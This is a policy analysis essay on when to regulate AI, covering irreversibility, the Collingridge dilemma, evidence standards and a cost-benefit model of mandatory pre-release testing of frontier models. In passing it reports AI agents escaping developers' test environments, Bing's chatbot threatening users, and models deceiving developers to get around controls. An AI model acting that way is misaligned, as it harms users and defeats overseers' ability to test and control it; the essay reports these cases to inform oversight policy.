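Environmental economists have studied the choice between acting now and waiting for decades, because both pollution and pollution rules can be hard to reverse. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* weighs the sunk costs of a regulation, such as equipment that factories can't resell, against the "sunk benefits" of avoiding lasting damage. According to *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing*, the difficulty of reversing a policy is a reason to act later and do less, while the difficulty of reversing damage is a reason to act sooner and do more.

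The economist Charles Sims writes that economic irreversibility, which includes politicians' reluctance to change course, is often the stronger of these influences, and that would usually favour delay. But he re-examines the result for cases where pollution could pass a tipping point and cause irreversible damage. Those cases are closer to the AI disasters that worry governments, so the general finding is a weak argument for delaying rules against catastrophe.

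### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, observed that governments can easily change a technology early in its life but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies this problem to AI, quoting his best-known line, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". A hospital or power company may discover a fault in an AI system only after its daily work depends on that system.

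Carvão and colleagues connect the dilemma with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology. The two problems call for different remedies, because a faster legislature would help with pacing but would still know too little at the start.

Collingridge proposed ways to keep technology under control, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that researchers often cite his dilemma and neglect his remedies. He advised keeping several technologies available so that society doesn't depend on one, choosing technologies that still work tolerably when people make mistakes, and preferring decisions that people can correct later. A company that can switch between several developers' AI models, for example, would lose less if one model proved dangerous or a government suddenly shut it off.

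Since Collingridge wrote, governments have controlled many risks better than his dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes some of these successes to the familiarity of the mechanisms involved. For example, a new kind of factory may emit pollutants that scientists already understand. Nuclear power and aviation are harder to analyse, but a fairly small number of competent organisations run the equipment and can build in several layers of protection. The article predicts more difficulty controlling technologies whose abilities are broad and poorly defined.

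AI has features of both groups. Training a frontier model resembles nuclear power because it takes place in a few large facilities. Once a developer publishes the weights, almost anyone can use the model for almost anything. Governments therefore have the most control before release, when they know least about how people will use the model.

### How governments could lose the ability to act

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) identifies 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI even if they later agreed that they should. It rates five of these almost impossible to reverse. The restraint it describes is an international agreement that would ban training above a compute threshold, move AI chips into monitored data centres and let countries verify each other's compliance.

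One of the five is continued progress in efficiency, which lets smaller groups of chips train dangerous models. Another is the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it. A frontier model may need 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. But Barnett thinks it is possible to reverse AI companies' political influence and governments' refusal to accept inspections.

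He admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early to keep their options open. He recommends tracking AI chips, keeping chip factories from spreading to more countries, developing ways to monitor what chips do, requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents, and talking to China. He argues that these steps would cost relatively little today, and none would halt development.

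The case is strongest for steps that would help under many different policies, such as research on monitoring and better reporting. It is weaker for his proposal to limit direct chip sales to small buyers and steer them towards cloud services, because that would make these buyers dependent on a few large companies. He doesn't estimate what his proposals would cost or how likely each of the 15 developments is. His argument about invisible points of no return would justify acting early at any date, so it can't show that now is the right time. His ratings are still useful for deciding which losses are permanent enough to justify acting before the evidence is complete.

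### How much proof to require

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said that AI policy had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that governments should require strong evidence of the risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

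Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that too high a standard of proof makes the proof harder to get. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, which leaves subtler harms undocumented.

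They compare recent calls for more evidence with older campaigns to delay regulation. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay, later said that the demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

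These cases are better evidence for disclosure duties than for restrictions based on predictions. Tobacco companies disputed harm that scientists had already measured, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the energy industry's own documents described climate risks. The missing evidence about AI catastrophes may not be in anyone's files. Historians also have more reason to study delays that led to deaths than warnings of harm that never happened, so the famous cases make delay look like a mistake more often than it is. And an argument that a tobacco company misused can still be right about AI.

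Casper and colleagues would apply different standards to substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to document their tests. Scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because that rule will produce evidence.

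They list 15 such process measures, including registering frontier models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, although California and New York have since adopted several. They consider the harm from some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible. They are probably right about registration, but a duty to report faults can discourage a company from looking for them, so process rules also need careful design.

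The California report moved closer to this position. Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence includes modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would be destructive. They recommended more disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but did not endorse any particular bill.

In July 2025 the 17 researchers, joined by three contributors to the California report, made similar proposals in the journal *Science*. They acknowledged that people had sometimes used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, and asked governments to encourage testing before release and to protect independent researchers. They also listed their business ties, after Casper and colleagues criticised the 2024 article for omitting five authors' ties.

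Both sides therefore agree on much of what governments should do first, but they still differ on how much proof a government needs before it restricts developers. The proof required depends on what each mistake would cost, so no single standard can be right. In the five-year example, a permanent rule is worth adopting if it has at least a 43% chance of being the beneficial kind. If it would also prevent the 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, a 14% chance is enough. If a harmful version would cause that disaster, the required chance rises to 56%.

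### Ways to act and learn together

The *Science* article recommends if-then rules, which settle in advance what a government will do if particular evidence appears. For example, a law could begin with reporting duties and require outside audits once any model can complete a specified cyberattack in a test. People who disagree about when that will happen can still agree on the response. The weakness is that developers would have a reason to keep their measured results below the trigger, an example of Goodhart's law.

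An expiry date ends a law unless legislators renew it, so a harmful rule can't survive just because nobody bothers to repeal it. But a good rule can also lapse through neglect. The table uses the original five-year example and varies the chance that legislators will act on what they learn after the first year.

| Chance that legislators act | Permanent rule, repealed if harmful | One-year rule, renewed if beneficial | Wait, then adopt if beneficial |
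|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8.5bn | $8.5bn | $8.0bn |
| 70% | $6.7bn | $6.1bn | $5.6bn |
| 30% | $4.3bn | $2.9bn | $2.4bn |

If the legislature is unreliable, the permanent rule works best because it does more good than harm on average. If a harmful version of the rule cost $5 billion a year instead of $3 billion, the expiry date would be better. Legislators should therefore choose the default they would prefer if nobody ever looked at the rule again.

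Expiry dates have had mixed results. Congress let its ten-year ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004, but in 2006 it made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act that it had set to expire. A short deadline can also make a good rule look useless during its trial, because a developer has little reason to build a five-year security programme for a rule that may disappear after one year.

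A scheduled review keeps the rule in force while someone examines it, which suits rules that would be dangerous to drop by accident. But legislators can ignore the findings, as California's can with the yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions. Reviews work better if legislators specify in the law what data the reviewers will use, and if officials start collecting those data before the rule takes effect, so that reviewers know what companies were doing without it.

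A disclosure duty produces evidence whether or not legislators ever adopt a stricter rule, and repealing the duty costs little. In the five-year example, a study that is right 60% of the time isn't worth a year's wait. If companies' records raised its accuracy to 80%, waiting would be worth $2.7 billion more than immediately adopting the rule permanently. Even the highest cost estimate for federal reporting is tiny by comparison.

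But disclosure alone won't stop a disaster while the evidence accumulates. If the danger is close, legislators can also temporarily ban the specific irreversible step, such as publishing the weights of a model that can help people build biological weapons.

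## A worked analysis: mandatory testing before release

In the autumn of 2026, company leaders and members of Congress proposed laws that would make developers submit new frontier models for outside testing. The strongest versions would let officials block a model's release. Such a rule might prevent a disaster, but it would delay useful models and could push work abroad or give officials a power they misuse.

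### The proposals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a law based on five principles. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the terms:

1. Developers would assess the risks of the models they release and of those they train or use internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run compulsory tests.
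3. Evaluators would work inside each company with access like that of employees.
4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Officials could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

States could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied. Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His essay followed a fuller framework that Anthropic published in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

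Congress has several related bills before it. On September 29, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection blocks. Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The failed request is therefore weak evidence of how many senators support the bill.

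An earlier Warner bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, but would not let the agency block the model. Under the House's FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would license outside evaluators. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development only if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

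The example below follows Amodei's version, in which a government agency or licensed evaluator tests each covered model and officials can block its release.

### What would happen without the law

Frontier models would still get a good deal of outside testing. The White House Accord and the Illinois law will both bring in outside auditors. President Trump's voluntary review lets an NSA-led group examine a model for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it has postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

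The benefits of a testing law don't include catching faults that these measures would catch anyway. The law would mainly add an enforceable consequence, because a company that ignores a bad audit under the Accord faces no penalty.

Officials already interfere with releases. Besides the June order against Anthropic, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites a restricted two-week rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A statute could make government less arbitrary if it replaced such improvised action with a defined procedure. If it left the older powers in place, developers would face those as well as the new procedure.

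The baseline may soon change. Leaders of the incoming Democratic majority have joined calls for an AI bill, although the White House may resist one (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Senator Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before release (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). If Congress seems likely to pass her plan, analysts should compare Amodei's plan with both hers and current law.

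### The central estimate

Only one of the inputs below comes from a published source. The others are illustrative, chosen to show how the calculation works.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of disaster without the law | 0.1% | Illustrative |
| Deaths in the disaster | 1 million | Illustrative |
| Value of an avoided death | $13 million | Department of Transportation, rounded |
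| Cut in the risk from covered models | 30% | Illustrative |
| Share of development that moves away | 10% | Illustrative |
| Danger of that work after it moves | 1.5 times as high | Illustrative |
| Testing and administration | $0.3 billion a year | Illustrative |
| Benefits lost through delay | $1 billion a year | Illustrative |

The disaster would cost $13 trillion, so the expected harm without the law is $13 billion a year. Testing removes 30% of the risk from the 90% of development that stays, which cuts total risk by 27%. Under the leakage formula given earlier, the work that moves away adds back 5%, so total risk falls by 22%. That reduction is worth about $2.9 billion a year. The law costs $1.3 billion a year, so the country's net gain is about $1.6 billion a year.

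The 30% figure depends on how many dangerous faults evaluators detect and how often their findings lead to a repair or a blocked release. Even an excellent test has no value if nobody acts on the results. For example, evaluators might detect half of the dangerous faults, and their findings might lead to a repair or a blocked release 60% of the time.

The figure also assumes that the law covers models during internal training and use, as Amodei's first principle does. Tests just before release would not have prevented agents from escaping OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments in 2026. A law without this coverage would probably reduce the risk by less than 30%.

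The $1 billion for delay could represent ten models a year, each held back for 30 days and each worth $100 million a month more to users than the model it replaces. The estimate for testing may be too low. Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture costs $200 million a year, and if the law made four other developers spend as much, they would spend $800 million a year between them. Total costs would then be at most $2.1 billion, still less than the benefit. Some of that spending belongs in the baseline, because the Accord's signatories have already promised to hire auditors.

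### What would reverse the result

The next table changes one input at a time and shows where the law stops being worth its cost.

| Input | Central value | The law loses money if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of development that moves away | 10% | above 25% |
| Yearly chance of disaster | 0.1% | below about 0.045% |
| Cut in the risk from covered models | 30% | below about 17% |
| Danger of work that moves | 1.5 times | above 2.7 times |
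| Benefits lost through delay | $1bn | above about $2.6bn |
| Deaths in the disaster | 1 million | below about 455,000 |

If 25% of development moved away, the law would still cut total risk by 10%, but that benefit would only equal the law's cost. The law would backfire only if more than 37.5% moved.

The law would still have a net benefit if either of two estimates were modestly wrong, but errors in both could produce a net loss. If testing cut the risk by 20% instead of 30%, the net benefit would be about $0.4 billion a year. If 15% of development moved away instead of 10%, it would be about $1 billion a year. With both changes, the law would produce a net loss of about $65 million a year.

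If a 30-day review costs $1 billion a year, the delay limit is reached when reviews average about 77 days, and longer reviews cost more than they are worth. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days applies to using a model for AI research and need not delay its release, so this estimate leaves out the wait's costs and benefits.

### Which inputs to research first

Suppose officials think testing is equally likely to cut the risk by 10% or by 50%. The law would lose about $0.8 billion a year in the first case and gain $3.9 billion in the second. If officials found out which is true before adopting the law, they could reject it in the first case and avoid the loss. Since that case has a 50% chance of being true, the information is worth an average of about $0.4 billion for each year the law would last.

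Within months, an agency could learn a good deal about how well evaluators detect dangerous faults. It could ask developers to plant faults in some test models, mix these with sound ones, and count how many faults the evaluators find. It should also record how often they wrongly fail a sound model. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a poor score would be more informative than a good one.

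The analysis should next consider how long reviews take. The Commerce Department and the NSA-led group are already examining models, so they could publish the length of each review and how much it delays the release.

Leakage matters less than its prominence in political debate suggests. The law has a net benefit whether none or 20% of development would move abroad, so finding out which is right would not change the decision. The question would be worth studying if more than 25% could plausibly move. That is unlikely for frontier training, which needs chips that are scarce outside the United States. Amodei would also tighten export controls and end China's remote access to data centres, which would make moving even harder.

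No study will measure the chance of disaster soon, but officials only need to judge whether it is above or below 0.045% a year.

### Effects on private safeguards

The estimate assumes that companies keep up their other precautions. If they relaxed them once a model had passed its test, and this added back more than 12% of the original risk, the law would no longer be worth its cost.

A pass mark encourages this, especially if it is badly chosen. The FRONTIER Act's standard is risk mitigation "adequate to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk", according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Read literally, that standard would pass a model with $50 billion of expected benefits and $40 billion of expected harm, even if a $1 billion safeguard could halve the harm. A better standard would also require the developer to have taken every precaution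 worth its cost.

Amodei's liability clause works against displacement, because a company that passed the test could still lose a lawsuit for neglecting an obvious precaution. Letting states set stricter rules also helps, but the Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would override state AI laws. If the federal tests proved weak, states could not compensate with stricter rules of their own.

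### Effects on smaller developers

The June framework's revenue and spending thresholds exempt most small companies. But the spending threshold still covers a start-up that spends $1 billion on research before it has any sales, and a long review would hurt such a company most.

A shortage of evaluators could make this worse. If the government licensed only three, established developers might book most of their time in advance. A paper from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) warns of such "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Amodei's second principle could ease the shortage by allowing government agencies to run tests as well. The law would still need to guarantee every developer a test date.

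Licensing evaluators quickly also risks approving some who haven't been properly vetted. The Pentagon relies on private assessors to check its contractors' cybersecurity. Shaw (2026), in *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses In Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks*, reports that auditors examined 11 of these assessors and found that two had received authorisation without signing the required background agreements and codes of conduct. This doesn't show that the two assessors did poor work, but it does show that a licence doesn't guarantee that the required checks were done.

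### Effects on research and disclosure

A developer has a reason not to look too closely for problems before the official test if it knows a bad finding could block its model. The duty to assess risks would make this worse if officials punished companies for what they honestly reported in their assessments. Embedded evaluators reduce the problem because they can look for risks themselves.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count as a critical safety incident, but only "outside a designed evaluation". This protection is useful because a company can build a test that tempts its model to deceive, and any deception during the test won't count as an incident. Amodei's plan needs a similar clause.

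Warner's July bill would give independent experts subsidised access to a secure place to test models, but it allows limits on what they publish to protect companies' proprietary information as well as classified material. A developer could use that wording to hide an embarrassing result. Limiting the restriction to details that would help an attacker or reveal real trade secrets would remove most of that risk.

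### Coverage that goes out of date

The estimate assumes that all the risk comes from covered development. If covered development accounted for less than about 45% of the risk and the costs stayed the same, the law would no longer be worthwhile. The June framework's threshold of 10^25 operations could miss many dangerous models within a few years as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing the threshold with capability tests.

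Warner's bill uses capability as its criterion from the start, covering any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at seriously dangerous tasks. This criterion would not go out of date as a numerical threshold does, but a developer may not know whether someone else could modify its model in that way. The bill lets a company contest a requirement to register a model, which helps correct mistakes.

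A bill that is vague about what it covers can also lose votes. In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a separate bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI. He asked whether doctors would have to build one into software for analysing prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

### Misuse of the power to block

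Officials could use their power over releases to punish a company they dislike, or to approve a dangerous model from one they favour. The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic shows how such punishment might happen. A government that wanted a company to drop its limits on military use could threaten to delay the company's next model.

The central estimate leaves a margin of about $1.6 billion a year. If the chance of misuse were 10% a year, each case would have to cost about $16 billion on average to eliminate that margin. Blocking a model that defenders need during a wave of cyberattacks might cost that much. A lasting loss of political freedom would be harder to value in dollars, and it could be a reason to reject the power even if the estimated benefits exceeded the costs.

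Amodei's fifth principle creates this danger, and its wording determines how large the danger is. In June he limited the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. InfoCom reported that he also wanted guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

De Mooy's criteria suggest what those guarantees should contain. She accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle, but wants published thresholds, fixed time limits, understandable outcomes and accountability. She sees no conflict between openness and security, because the technical limits in export rules have long been public while the government's assessment methods have stayed secret. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* adds that secret criteria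 make even a correct decision look like favouritism.

A good clause would let a model go on sale if officials missed their deadline, require them to give written reasons for blocking one, and allow a quick court appeal. An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the power. A 2025 Senate bill on AI testing would end its programme after seven years unless renewed, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

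### Three alternatives

The alternatives below use the same $13 trillion disaster and the same assumption that work becomes 1.5 times as dangerous if it moves. All the inputs in the table are illustrative.

| Policy | Cut in covered risk | Share that moves | Yearly cost | Net reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with power to block | 30% | 10% | $1.3bn | 22% |
| Testing without power to block | 15% | 3% | $0.4bn | 13% |
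| Liability with compulsory insurance | 15% | 5% | $0.5bn | 12% |
| Disclosure only | 3% | none | $0.05bn | 3% |

Disclosure gets a low figure because California already requires much of it and New York soon will, so a federal law would add little for the largest developers. A coalition of advocacy groups argued in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), that transparency will keep falling short without binding standards. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* prefers standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are usually voluntary. It says companies are usually eager to adopt them and NIST keeps them up to date. Voluntary standards may work for precautions that are easy to take, but they are weakest when following them would delay a valuable release.

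Under liability with compulsory insurance, no official has to approve each model. The yearly cost in the table covers the insurer's expenses but not the money it pays to victims, because those payments only move an existing loss from one person to another. The 15% reduction is optimistic if insurers can't tell a safe developer from a careless one. The Senate draft that Stan describes would create a duty of care for AI companies, which could serve as the liability half of this policy.

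Warner's July bill is a real example of testing without the power to block a release. The law firm King & Spalding notes that release wouldn't depend on the NSA finishing its tests. The NSA's security guidance would be voluntary. Miranda Bogen of CDT doubts that outside testers can change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools", which is why the table halves the reduction in risk. But the 21 days would also give operators of power grids and other essential systems time to test their own defences against the model.

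The bill has two weaknesses. Its minimum fine of $100,000 a day is small for a company with annual revenue of $65 billion, which takes in about $178 million a day. The bill also requires developers to give the NSA access to the model's weights, which could make the weights easier to steal, as with the hypothetical state archive. A law could avoid this risk by letting the agency test models on the developer's own computers.

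The best policy depends on how likely the disaster is.

| Policy | Net gain at 0.05% a year | At 0.1% | At 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with power to block | $0.13bn | $1.56bn | $4.42bn |
| Testing without power to block | $0.45bn | $1.30bn | $2.99bn |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | $0.26bn | $1.03bn | $2.56bn |
| Disclosure only | $0.15bn | $0.34bn | $0.73bn |

The full proposal, which includes the power to block, is the best choice only if the yearly chance of disaster is above about 0.077%. Between 0.045% and 0.077%, it is better than nothing but worse than testing without that power. Even at 0.1%, its lead over the next-best option is only about $260 million a year, so a little more delay or one serious misuse would eliminate it.

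Legislators could also combine these policies by requiring tests, allowing releases without prior approval, keeping companies liable, and letting officials intervene only when the danger is severe and imminent. The FRONTIER Act includes an emergency power of this kind, which lets officials suspend development in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk." A combined law would avoid most of the routine delay, though officials might hesitate until it was too late. Given these numbers, it deserves serious study before Congress requires approval for every release.

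### A checklist for any proposal

1. What harm would the rule prevent, and why won't companies, courts or existing laws prevent it anyway?
2. What will the baseline look like on the day the rule takes effect?
3. Which clause reduces the risk, by what mechanism, and what evidence shows that it works?
4. How much of the activity would move beyond the rule's reach, and how dangerous would it be there?
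5. What would the rule cost, including delays and products that companies would never launch?
6. At what value of each uncertain input does the answer change, and what happens if two inputs are wrong together?
7. Which clauses might weaken private safeguards, protect large companies, deter people from looking for faults, miss new dangers or let officials abuse their power? How could legislators rewrite them?
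8. Would disclosure, liability or a milder version of the same rule do more good for its cost?
9. Which study could change the decision soonest, and could anything irreversible happen before it is finished?
10. Who will measure the results, starting when, and how can legislators change or end the rule if it fails?
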